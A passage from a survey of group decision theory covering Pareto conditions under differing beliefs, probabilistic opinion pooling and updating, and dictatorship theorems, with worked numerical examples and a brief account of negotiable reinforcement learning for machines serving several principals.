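| Dick | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Jane | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Averaged tastes | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Dick prefers F to G because he thinks F is better if E doesn't happen, and he gives E a probability of only 0.1. Jane prefers F because she thinks it is better if E happens, and she gives E a probability of 0.3. Dick would prefer F only if E's probability were below about 0.133, and Jane only if it were above about 0.267. No shared probability would lead both to prefer F, so their agreement is spurious in the same way as the duellists'. If the household averages their utilities, G is slightly better whether or not E happens, so the household chooses G whatever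 it believes about E. The restricted condition allows this. It also allows the household to use Dick's probability and Jane's utility, for example if Dick knows more about E.

Raiffa also thought that when averages conflict with a choice that all the experts favour, the averages are the better guide. Gilboa and colleagues give a political reason for wanting a theorem that allows compromise. If it were impossible to combine everyone's preferences, a party that won by an incidental majority might feel excused from representing anyone else.

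### Telling bets from useful trades

The restricted condition also excludes some agreements that seem sound. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) describes Agnes, who has an idea for a company that will either make $10 million or lose the $1 million needed to start it. She gives success a probability of 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the probability at 0.3, but he would risk $1 million for half the profit, since he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. They disagree about the chances, so the restricted condition doesn't apply. But Barry would invest at any probability above 1/6, and Agnes is better off with the deal whatever the probability is, so the deal doesn't depend on their different estimates.

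Gilboa and colleagues compare this deal with a bet on the price of oil. Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks the probability that oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year is 2/3, while Bill thinks it is 1/3. If they bet their dollars on it, each expects to end up with $1.33. The bet is mathematically the same as a swap between Alice and Bob, who each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob the reverse, so if she trades her banana for his apple, both gain by a third. The swap makes them both better off, since neither can be wrong about which fruit they like. But Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, and no shared probability would make both of them expect to gain from the bet.

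They therefore propose *no-betting Pareto*, which has two requirements. Everyone affected by the choice must prefer f to g, and there must be a single probability distribution, not necessarily anyone's actual belief, under which they would all prefer f. The belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong is stricter, since an act must be better under every weighted average of people's beliefs. If Agnes thought success had a probability of only 0.1, Barry would lose money on average according to her beliefs, so her deal would fail the belief-neutral test but still pass the no-betting one.

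Mongin would discount even some agreements that involve no uncertainty. In a variant of his bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and help the poor. Each of two camps wants a different one of these effects enough to accept the other. Mongin denies that their agreement should bind anyone. If he is right, it is hard to see why the fruit swap should count, since Alice wants it for the apples and Bob for the bananas. The case for discounting agreement seems stronger when it depends on incompatible beliefs.

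No-betting Pareto still allows some agreements that depend on incompatible beliefs. Qu's *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (2017) adapts an example from the economist David Kreps. Alice and Bob are considering buying a pillow for $90. If it contains goose down, they will resell it for $150 and share the profit. Otherwise they will cut it open, and whoever guessed the filling wrongly will pay the whole price and a further $10 to the other person.

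| | Goose down | Feather | Polyester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Bob's probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Alice's gain | $30 | −$100 | $10 |
| Bob's gain | $30 | $10 | −$100 |

Each expects to gain $1, mostly at the other's expense. The bet passes the no-betting test because both would still want it if they shared the belief that goose down has a probability of 0.7, feather 0.2 and polyester 0.1. But the only probability they actually agree on is 0.1 for goose down, which contradicts that belief. Qu's criterion, *belief-consistent Pareto*, therefore requires the shared belief to match people's own probabilities wherever these agree. Under any shared belief that gives goose down 0.1, Alice and Bob together expect 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 90 = −$75, so at least one of them must expect to lose.

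We can use the same trick to show that no-betting Pareto is too strong a condition on an SEU group. Suppose all the members prefer f to g, for whatever reasons, and there is an outcome that they all prefer to another. Choose an event to which everyone gives a tiny probability, and change both acts so that, if it happens, f gives the better of these outcomes and g the worse one. If the event is unlikely enough, all the members still prefer f. They would also prefer f if they were all certain of the event, so no-betting Pareto requires the group to prefer f too. The effect of the changes vanishes as the event's probability shrinks to zero, so the group can't rank the original f below the original g. The group must therefore satisfy semi-strong Pareto, which again leads to dictators. The trick fails under Qu's criterion, because the shared belief must give the event the same tiny probability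 as everyone does.

Qu's criterion can be sensitive to small differences in beliefs. If Bob gave goose down a probability of 0.11 and feather 0.79, he and Alice would no longer agree about any of the fillings, and the bet would pass. The problem disappears if they agree about enough other events, as people do in Savage's framework. The first half of the proof for the restricted condition shows that a shared belief matching all their agreed probabilities must then be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's beliefs, so the probability of goose down can't be much above 0.11 and the bet fails again.

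Qu concedes that the criterion is hard to apply because it requires knowing people's beliefs, whereas the no-betting test requires knowing only their utilities. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who don't have a single probability.

### Fixing the weights, or leaving the beliefs open

The restricted condition doesn't fix the weights, so it may not fix the group's tastes either. If there are at least as many members as outcomes, their utilities are usually varied enough that suitable weights can produce any group utility. Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gets definite weights by requiring a rule that covers every profile. The rule averages the members' probabilities with equal weights, sets each member's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, and adds up their utilities.

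Two of Brandl's six conditions matter most. *Restricted monotonicity* applies when a member who was indifferent to everything acquires preferences. Suppose the group had been indifferent between f and g, and the member's new beliefs give each act's outcomes the same chances as the group's old beliefs did. The group must then rank f and g as this member does. *Independence of redundant acts* requires the group's ranking of a set of acts to stay the same if members change their minds only about acts that duplicate acts in the set. An act is a duplicate if every member finds it exactly as good as the same act in the set.

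The other four conditions are more routine. The group must be indifferent to everything if all its members are, and no member can impose a belief on it. Small changes in preferences must have small effects, and the rule must treat members alike. Brandl proves that with at least three members and four outcomes, only this rule meets all six conditions, apart from profiles in which everyone has the same tastes or exactly opposed ones.

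This rule aggregates beliefs and tastes separately and has no dictator, so by Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem it must sometimes override a preference that everyone shares. For example, averaging makes the garden committee indifferent between the two seed mixes. The result also depends on which outcomes we include. If we add an outcome that is much worse than bare soil for Ada but not for Ben, her other utilities move closer together and her preferences between flowers and vegetables count for less. Brandl therefore thinks the rule is appropriate only if the outcomes include the best and worst possible ones for each person.

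Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to using one theorem to settle both a group's beliefs and its tastes, because the group's beliefs should depend on evidence, whereas weighing its members' interests is an ethical question. So they look for a Pareto condition that constrains only the group's utility.

They rely on events to which almost everybody must give nearly the same probability. Suppose a bet depends on whether the first decimal digit of the rainfall figure is odd. The forecaster who thinks all amounts equally likely gives this a probability of 0.5, and the one who thinks larger amounts more likely gives it 0.55. The latter's probability falls to 0.505 for the second digit and 0.5005 for the third. Anyone whose beliefs vary smoothly with the amount of rain will give a late enough digit a probability close to 0.5 of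 being odd.

Their condition applies to sequences of bets on later and later digits, or on similar events. If every member prefers one sequence to another by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero, the group must not have the opposite preference. Along these sequences, members' values for the bets approach their values for lotteries with known chances, so a version of Harsanyi's theorem applies. If all members strictly prefer some lottery to some other, the group satisfies the condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with no negative weights. The group's probabilities can be anything. Dick and Jane's household must value r between 0.1 and 0.4, but it could give E a probability of 0.6 on a specialist's advice. The theorem also covers members who aren't SEU maximisers, such as people who value an act at its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities.

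Mongin and Pivato separate beliefs from tastes in another way. They distinguish a source of uncertainty that everyone agrees about from one that people may disagree about, and apply the Pareto principle only to gambles on the first. The group then has its own probabilities for the second source, which need not be related to its members' probabilities. In an alternative compromise, they keep the full Pareto principle, and the group forms no probabilities for the second source.

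### Who should decide about people's own risks?

Under most of these conditions, a group can act against the wishes of all its members. If the shop added a small gift to the kitchen mix, a garden committee that used averages would buy that mix, even though Ada and Ben might both still prefer the meadow mix. Nobody else has a stake in the garden, so it isn't clear for whose sake the committee would overrule them. A government that did this to its citizens would be acting paternalistically.

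A defender of the full Pareto principle can have the group combine its members' expected utilities directly, instead of combining their beliefs and tastes first. Each person's expected utility then reflects their own view of the risks. The economist Yves Sprumont has proposed a rule of this kind, which puts everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds up their expected utilities. The rule respects every shared preference, but the group no longer has a single probability and a single utility.

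Pivato and Tchouante report that Sprumont and Darrell Duffie reject restricted conditions partly because people's utilities may depend on the state. Ada and Cleo make the same choices in the garden, but Ada gives a dry summer probability 0.8 and Cleo gives it 0.5. If a third person also gives it 0.5, the restricted condition covers that person's agreements with Cleo about bets on the weather, but not the same agreements with Ada. Whether an agreement counts would then depend on probabilities that no one can infer from choices in the garden.

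Combining beliefs and tastes first also makes the group's decision depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we treat the duel as a single outcome instead of dividing it by who wins. Both men value it at 0.1 and agree that it will happen if they choose it, so even the restricted condition applies. A group that averages their utilities then favours the duel. If we divide the outcome by who wins, the average utility is −2 either way, and the group opposes it. Combining expected utilities directly gives 0.1 in both cases. Mongin finds this objection powerful and attributes a general form of it to John Broome and to Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse. Almost anything we call an outcome has further uncertain consequences, so it is hard to justify respecting agreement about outcomes but not about acts.

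The case for restricting the principle depends on treating beliefs differently from tastes. Some economists regard probabilities as only a device for describing choices, which leaves no reason to treat them differently from tastes. Gilboa and colleagues reply that we ask experts for probabilities but not for tastes, and that we expect people to change their probabilities when they learn something. They also point out that if Ann were certain of a high oil price and Bill of a low one, events would prove one of them wrong. It is less clear that events could do this for their actual probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, since either price is compatible with both.

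How the group uses its ranking also matters. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say that the men's agreement can't justify the duel, but not that anyone should stop it. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that what citizens decide unanimously should become law. A decision can have authority because of who made it, even if the preferences behind it give a planner no reason to favour the result. Qu defends some paternalism towards people who want to bet against each other, but worries that stricter criteria would block too much useful trade.

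Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, investigates how much authority a group can give people over their own affairs. Mori calls a group paternalistic if it overrides someone's preference when only that person's outcome is at stake. A rule that makes an unwilling car passenger wear a seatbelt is an example, even if the passenger and the group both want to avoid injuries. When people have different beliefs, they may also disagree about whose outcome is at stake. In an example adapted from Mori, two neighbours, Nora and Otto, would each like a prize, and two plans give out prizes as follows.

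| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Otto's probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Plan f gives prizes to | both | Nora | nobody |
| Plan g gives prizes to | nobody | Otto | both |

Nora thinks that Otto's chance of a prize is 1/2 under either plan, while her own is 3/4 under f and 1/4 under g. She concludes that the choice affects only her chance and that the group should choose f. Otto thinks that Nora's chance is 1/2 under either plan, while his own is 1/4 under f and 3/4 under g. He concludes that the group should choose g, so the group can't defer to both of them.

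Mori therefore makes the group defer to a person only when everyone agrees on the chances of all the outcomes. Mori assumes that each person's utility is the sum of a part for their own outcome and a part for other people's outcomes, and that at least one person cares about their own. An SEU group then satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a positively weighted sum of the parts for people's own outcomes and its probability is a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. The group still has to accept a passenger's attitude to known risks, but not the passenger's belief that an accident is very unlikely.

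Respecting people's authority in this way can also conflict with respecting their agreement. Suppose Nora and Otto each gain 1 from drinking wine and lose 2 if the other drinks. Both would rather that neither drank than that both did. But a group that defers to each of them about their own glass must prefer that both drink, even though there is no uncertainty.

### When two people are each missing something

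Mongin and Pivato also object to the restricted condition because of what they call *complementary ignorance*. Brandl illustrates it with a race between three horses that two people initially think equally likely to win. One person then privately learns that horse 1 cannot race, and the other that horse 2 cannot.

| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
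| Second person | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both pieces of information | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two people are offered two bets. One pays each of them $1 if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and the other pays each of them $1 if horse 3 wins. Both people are indifferent between the bets and agree on each bet's chance of winning, so under the restricted condition the group must be indifferent too. But their combined information shows that horse 3 will win. If the bet on horses 1 and 2 paid $1.10 instead, both people would prefer it, and so would a group that averaged their beliefs, even though that bet is certain to lose.

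Changing the weights doesn't help, because any weighted average of one half and one half is one half. The table shows which agreements a group must follow under each condition, applying the conditions to strict preferences and using the $1.10 version of the horse bet.

| Condition | Duel | Agnes's deal | Pillow bet | Horse bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pareto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted Pareto | No | No | No | Yes |
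| No-betting Pareto | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief-consistent Pareto | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Almost-objective Pareto | No | No | No | No |

Only Pivato and Tchouante's condition and the compromise in which Mongin and Pivato give the group its own probabilities leave the group free to reject the horse bet, because neither constrains the group's beliefs. Mongin and Pivato also regard their other compromise as safe from complementary ignorance, an objection aimed mainly at averaging probabilities. But that compromise keeps the full Pareto principle, so the group would still have to follow the two bettors.

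Brandl replies that the problem disappears if the two people can share what they know and want to, as they would here. People may also disagree even without private information. The duellists, for example, may know the same facts and both be overconfident. Beliefs can also be combined by geometric pooling, which multiplies people's probabilities instead of averaging them and gives horse 3 probability 1.

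Mongin had raised a related difficulty in 1997. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, put it back, and tell no one its colour. Someone who draws a white ball gives a probability of only 0.1 to the event that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person has probably drawn a black one. Someone who draws a black ball gives this event a probability of 0.9. If both people say 0.1, an observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two and the event is certain. The observer should therefore reject a probability that both people accept. Both people would also change their minds if they heard each other's answers.

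The urn example is also a reason not to ignore people's preferences between uncertain acts altogether, as a planner who respects agreement only about outcomes might. In this example, those preferences would reveal both people's probabilities, and from these the planner could work out for certain whether the event had happened.

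## What happens to the group's beliefs and decisions as evidence comes in?

When the members of a group learn something, the group can combine their beliefs and then update the result, or let each member update first and then combine their beliefs. The two orders can lead to different group beliefs.

Suppose something is eating the lettuces in a community garden. Two members, Rosa and Sam, agree that it must be a rabbit, pigeons or slugs, but disagree about which is most likely. Then they learn that it isn't slugs. Each updates by Bayes' rule, which here means dividing the probabilities of the two remaining possibilities by their sum.

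| | Rabbit | Pigeons | Slugs | Rabbit, if not slugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Sam | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Geometric pool | 0.311 | 0.180 | 0.509 | 0.634 |

If the group averages first and then updates on "not slugs", its probability for a rabbit is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. If Rosa and Sam update first, their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.5, which average to 0.625. According to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), Dalkey noted this problem in 1975. The results differ because updating the average gives more weight to whoever thought the evidence more probable. Rosa gave "not slugs" probability 0.8 and Sam gave it 0.2, so her new opinion counts four times as much as his: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

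*Geometric pooling* avoids the problem. It sets

p₀(s) = c · p₁(s)^w₁ · … · pₙ(s)^wₙ,

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two members and equal weights, we multiply their probabilities for each state, take the square root and rescale. The group then gives a rabbit probability 0.634 in either order. Rosa thinks a rabbit three times as likely as pigeons and Sam thinks them equally likely, so the group thinks a rabbit √3 times as likely, whatever anyone thought about slugs.

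The same is true of evidence that doesn't rule anything out. Suppose the evidence multiplies every member's probability for state s by L(s), before rescaling. The pooled probability for s is then multiplied by L(s) to the power w₁ + … + wₙ, which equals L(s) because the weights sum to 1. Statisticians call this property *external Bayesianity*.

Dietrich points out that a group that averages its members' beliefs again whenever they change is open to a *Dutch book*, a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, a bookmaker sells the group a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if a rabbit is to blame, with a refund if it is slugs. This price is fair if the group's probability for the rabbit, given that it isn't slugs, is 0.7. The group also accepts an even bet of $3.75 that it isn't slugs. If it then learns that it isn't slugs, its new average for the rabbit is only 0.625, so it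 sells the ticket back for $62.50, a loss of $7.50. Winning the even bet reduces the total loss to $3.75. If it is slugs, the group gets its $70 back but loses the even bet, so it again loses $3.75.

The group could instead average its members' probabilities once and then update the result by Bayes' rule. This makes it consistent, but its beliefs depend on when it averaged. Two committees whose members now hold identical beliefs could disagree because one formed a week earlier.

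Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend geometric pooling when members interpret the same evidence differently, and *multiplicative pooling* when members have separate evidence. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the probabilities without taking roots. If separate evidence has moved two people from 0.5 to 0.7, geometric pooling and averaging both give 0.7, while multiplicative pooling gives 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

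### Pooling one event at a time

Averaging, for its part, has the advantage that the group's probability for an event depends only on its members' probabilities for that event. Geometric pooling lacks this property. If the group describes the possibilities as just "rabbit" and "not a rabbit", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for Rosa and 0.1 and 0.9 for Sam, the geometric pool for a rabbit is 0.290 instead of 0.311.

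Suppose there are at least three states, and a rule covers every possible list of members' probabilities. János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that the rule must be a weighted average if the group's probability for each event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group adopts the members' probabilities whenever these are all the same. The weights are never negative, add up to 1 and are the same for all events.

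To see why, let D_A(x) be the group's probability for event A when x lists its members' probabilities for A. Divide the states into three events, A, B and C. The group's probabilities must add up to 1, so

D_A(x) + D_B(y) + D_C(1 − x − y) = 1,

where we do the subtraction separately for each member. If everyone gives B probability 0, the group must too, because it would do so if the members agreed about everything else. So D_A(z) + D_C(1 − z) = 1 for every list z. If we let z be x + y and compare the two equations, we get

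D_A(x + y) = D_A(x) + D_B(y).

Setting x to 0 shows that D_A and D_B are the same function, so pooling the sum of two lists gives the same result as pooling each list and adding the results. Since probabilities can't be negative, the function must be a weighted sum with non-negative weights. The weights add up to 1 because the group must be certain of whatever all its members are certain of. Wagner notes in a tutorial that this equation, named after Augustin-Louis Cauchy, is central to many later pooling theorems.

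The proof needs three events. With only an event and its opposite, the group could adopt the middle opinion, as Dick, Jane and Sally did about E.

McConway also showed that pooling event by event amounts to requiring that the group's probabilities stay the same when it adds events to its list or drops them. A chairman then couldn't change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. But Dietrich and List point out that pooling this way stops the group from giving a member more weight on events within their expertise. It also seems unnatural for compound events, since it isn't clear why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore what its members think about snow and wind separately.

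Averaging can also make events dependent in the group's beliefs when every member considers them independent. Suppose Rosa gives probability 0.2 to rain on the garden's open day and 0.2 to a rise in the garden's rent, while Sam gives each 0.8. Both consider the events independent, so Rosa gives probability 0.04 to both happening and Sam gives it 0.64. The averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.34 for both, but independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it rains, a group that updates these averages will raise its probability of a rent rise from 0.5 to 0.68, because rain is evidence that Sam is the better forecaster.

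A rule that pools event by event can avoid this only by copying one member. Suppose there are at least four states, so that two events can be independent without either being certain or impossible. By the previous theorem, the rule must be a weighted average. Suppose some member has a weight w between 0 and 1, and every member considers the two events independent. Let that member give each event probability 0.8, and let everyone else give each 0.2. The average probability that both events occur then exceeds the product of their average probabilities by 0.36 × w(1 − w). This is above 0, so every weight must be 0 or 1 for the group to consider the events independent too.

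Laddaga had considered it a serious defect of averaging that it fails to preserve independence. Lehrer and Wagner used a result of this kind to answer him in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* (1983). If only a dictatorial rule preserves independence, it is hard to hold the failure against averaging in particular. Christian Genest and Wagner showed in 1987 that a much wider class of rules, including geometric pooling, has the same problem. Geometric pooling preserves independence when the only states are the four combinations of two events. But if members disagree about the finer details of one combination, their disagreement lowers that combination's pooled probability and can destroy the independence.

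Dietrich and List also doubt that a group should always preserve independence. Two events may be independent in everybody's beliefs by numerical coincidence, and the group has little reason to copy that. Dietrich and List find it more plausible to preserve independence when it reflects people's beliefs about what causes the events.

Pooling event by event is also incompatible with external Bayesianity unless there is a dictator. When a group updates its average probabilities, each member's weight is multiplied by the probability that member gave to the news and then rescaled. The weights stay the same whatever the members believe only if one weight is 1. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves that a dictator is also necessary under a weaker condition, which lets the group interpret its members' evidence in its own way.

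### A group that maximises expected utility and learns

Dietrich combines the pooling of beliefs with the pooling of tastes. He looks for a rule that gives the group an SEU ranking for every profile in some range, and imposes three conditions:

- *Dynamic rationality*: when all members learn that an event has happened, the group's new ranking is its old one updated by Bayes' rule, with its utility unchanged.
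- *Minimal Pareto*: if all members have the same probabilities for every event, and all are indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
- *Continuity*: small changes in the members' preferences have small effects on the group's.

Dietrich considers rules that cover every list of beliefs in which at least one state is possible for everyone. If the members' tastes are fixed and the number of states isn't two, Dietrich proves that such a rule meets these conditions exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant, and its probability is a geometric pool of theirs. If tastes can change too, the weights may depend on the members' tastes but not on their beliefs. As under ordinary Pareto indifference, the weights on utilities can be negative.

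If everyone learns that one of two states, s or t, has occurred, members' probabilities for all other states drop to zero. By dynamic rationality, the ratio of the group's probabilities for s and t can therefore depend only on the members' ratios for s and t. With a third state r, the ratio of s to t times the ratio of t to r must equal the ratio of s to r. So multiplying two lists of members' ratios must also multiply the group's ratios, and the only continuous rules that do this are products of powers of the members' ratios. The powers add up to 1 because the group must adopt any probability that all its members share. With only two states, learning that one is false leaves only the other, so averaging also satisfies dynamic rationality.

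To find the group's utility, Dietrich uses the fact that Bayes' rule changes beliefs but not utilities. The group's utility therefore can't depend on its members' beliefs, so we can work it out from the case where they all share the same beliefs and Harsanyi's theorem applies.

The theorem lets a group avoid a dictator because minimal Pareto is such a weak condition. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second man may have a better weapon. The first man gives probability 0.85 to being stronger, 0.05 to his opponent being stronger and 0.1 to his opponent having the better weapon. The second man gives the same three possibilities 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. The first man values winning at 1 and losing at −5, and the second values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Both want to fight, before and after they learn that the second man's weapon is no better. The table shows the duel's value to a group that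 weights the two men equally, where no duel is worth 0.

| How the group forms its beliefs | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Averages afresh each time | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Averages once, then updates | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| Pools geometrically | −0.74 | 0.01 |

A group that averages its members' probabilities again after the news still opposes the duel, although its earlier beliefs imply that it should now favour it. The group that uses geometric averaging changes its mind, as its earlier beliefs require. But all three groups initially oppose the duel, overruling both men.

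Dietrich defends such a weak condition by arguing that even agreement about probabilities can rest on conflicting beliefs. Suppose everyone thinks Brexit will harm the economy. Some think so because they believe government advisers predicted harm and are reliable, others because they believe the advisers denied it and were wrong. The restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler applies to this agreement, but minimal Pareto applies only if people also agree about the advisers. A similar problem arises with complementary ignorance, in which two people share a probability but have different information.

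Minimal Pareto also lets the group override agreement that seems harmless. Suppose Rosa and Sam both assign probability 0.5 to a rabbit, but Rosa assigns 0.45 to pigeons and 0.05 to slugs, while Sam does the reverse. The geometric pool assigns a rabbit 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.625. If both only want to win a prize, they are indifferent between betting on a rabbit and betting on a fair coin toss, but the group prefers to bet on the rabbit. This is why Dietrich conjectures that adding the restricted Pareto condition to dynamic rationality would force the group to adopt one member's beliefs, though the group could still combine everyone's tastes.

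Geometric pooling also gives a veto to any member whose beliefs have positive weight. If Rosa alone gives slugs probability 0, the group must too. This helps the group if she has checked, but not if she is merely overconfident. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that continuous, externally Bayesian rules that respect unanimous beliefs and treat members alike are also open to manipulation. For example, a member can exaggerate to bring the pool closer to their real opinion.

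Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, questions whether pooling and updating should give the same result in either order. Suppose Alice gives probability 0.9 to no outbreak of a disease and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. Averaging their new beliefs gives a mild outbreak probability 1/2, but averaging their original beliefs and then updating gives it 0.05/0.55 = 1/11. Yang thinks the second answer can be reasonable, because Alice thought an outbreak unlikely and so has lost credibility.

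Yang also proves a dictatorship theorem for a decision maker who has her own tastes and consults experts only about probabilities. The theorem assumes that she prefers what all the experts recommend, and that she values an act at least as highly as before if every expert comes to think better of it. If there are at least four states and the order of pooling and updating never matters, she must always adopt the beliefs of one particular expert. This holds even if she doesn't maximise expected utility. If the order has to be irrelevant only for events to which all the experts give the same probability, the qualifying rules are exactly the weighted averages. Learning that such an event occurred gives no evidence about which expert forecasts better, so the weights stay the same.

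### Weights that follow the evidence

A group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities has no single probability to update. But we can work out how it responds to learning that an event E has happened. What an act gives outside E no longer matters. The part of member i's SEU that comes from E is pᵢ(E) times Vᵢ(f), the member's expected utility for act f given E. So the group now ranks acts by

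a₁p₁(E)V₁(f) + … + aₙpₙ(E)Vₙ(f).

Updating on evidence E multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to E, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose Dick and Jane start with equal weights, and Dick gives E probability 0.1 while Jane gives it 0.3. After the update, Dick's weight is 1/4 and Jane's is 3/4.

| | At the start | If E happens | If E does not happen |
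|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Jane | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4375 |

This explains why a household with equal weights values the prize r more if E happens (0.325 of the best prize) than if it doesn't (about 0.231). Dick's and Jane's tastes are the same either way, but Jane likes r more than Dick does, and her tastes count for more when E happens.

The shift in weights works like a bet for influence. Jane thinks E has a 0.3 chance of raising her weight to 0.75, so she expects an average weight of 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.4375, or about 0.53. Dick, using his own probabilities, also expects about 0.53. Both expect to gain, even though their weights always add up to 1. They couldn't both expect this if they agreed on the probability of E, since Jane gains on average only if it is above 0.2 and Dick only if it is below 0.2. The bet therefore has the same weakness as Ann and Bill's bet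 on the price of oil.

If the group wants good forecasts, it makes sense to listen to Jane more after E happens. But this also gives her tastes more weight, which may be unfair to Dick, since his mistake about E doesn't make his wishes less important. Yang makes a similar distinction. Someone who consults outside experts can reasonably trust a poor forecaster less, but this might be unfair if a planner is acting on the experts' own behalf. One reply is that Dick accepted the same terms as Jane and would have gained if E hadn't happened. A group that kept their weights equal would also sometimes have to reject a plan that both of them wanted.

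Over time, the shift in weights can bring back a dictator. Suppose an event like E can happen each year, independently of other years, and Dick always gives it probability 0.1 and Jane 0.3. If it happens in three years out of every ten, Jane's weight is 0.82 after ten years and 0.99 after thirty. The household's tastes are then almost exactly hers, because her forecasts were better. If Dick learned from the record, their forecasts would move closer together and the weights would shift less each year.

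Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives this shift for a machine that acts over many steps on behalf of two people, or *principals*, with different beliefs. If no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other, the machine must at each step multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to the machine's observations so far. In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice, who is 90 per cent sure that it will look red, and Bob, who is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, both expect 27, while no robot with fixed weights can give both more than 20. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest writing such bets into contracts, provided that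 people will still honour them once they know who won. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, simulated a machine on a grid. One principal believed that its moves always succeed and wanted it to reach one goal, while the other believed that they fail a fifth of the time and wanted it to reach another. The machine headed for the second principal's goal, but turned towards the first's after eight successful moves. Only then did the second principal's estimate of their own prospects fall sharply, and they might be tempted to stop cooperating at that point.

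### Planning ahead or deciding again

A group that plans ahead with a weighted sum will follow its plan only if it lets the weights shift. Suppose Dick and Jane's household has chosen F, which both prefer to G. Once it learns whether E has happened, it can exchange F's outcome for G's. If it decides again with equal weights, it finds G's outcome slightly better in either case, as it did when it averaged their tastes. So it always makes the exchange and ends up with G, even though both preferred F at the start. An observer who judges only outcomes, as in the ex post approach that Hammond preferred, would also make the exchange.

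With the shifted weights, the household keeps F if E happens (0.26 against 0.21) and switches to G if it doesn't (about 0.056 against 0.05). It would have chosen this plan at the start if it had known about the exchange. But by his own probabilities, Dick values the plan at 0.035 and keeping F whatever happens at 0.053. Jane values the plan at 0.159 and keeping F at 0.131. A group that maximises a weighted sum can therefore be consistent over time and still choose plans that one member would have refused.

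Dick and Jane could protect F more simply by agreeing that any exchange needs both their consent. Dick wants to switch to G only if E happens, and Jane wants to switch only if it doesn't, so the household keeps F.

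## Is there still a dictator when nobody disagrees about probabilities?

If everyone in a group accepts the same probabilities, respect for unanimity doesn't lead to a dictator. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group can maximise any weighted sum of its members' utilities, and if all the weights are positive it satisfies strong Pareto. But the theorem concerns only one profile, so it doesn't restrict how the weights may change when tastes change. It also doesn't provide a way for the group to find out what its members want, and there is a separate dictatorship theorem for each of these two problems.

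### Arrow's theorem with utilities

Arrow asked for a rule that turns any list of individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out his conditions, which include weak Pareto and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Hylland and Zeckhauser also assumed a version of independence. With three or more alternatives, only rules with a dictator satisfy both of Arrow's conditions. Independence limits the group to its members' rankings of the two alternatives it is comparing, so the group can't consider how strongly people prefer one to the other.

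Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's theorem extends to rules based on utilities, even though preferences between lotteries fix the relative spacing of a person's utilities.

To test this, we need a version of independence that allows for utilities. It says that if every member's preferences between lotteries over any given subset of the alternatives are the same in two profiles, the group's preferences between those lotteries must be the same too. The group may use the strength of members' preferences, but must measure it using only the alternatives in the subset.

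Adding up utilities on a 0-to-1 scale violates this condition. With Ada's and Ben's usual utilities, flowers and vegetables both total 1.5, so the committee is indifferent. If Ada's utility for vegetables rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the committee prefers vegetables, although neither she nor Ben has changed how they rank the two.

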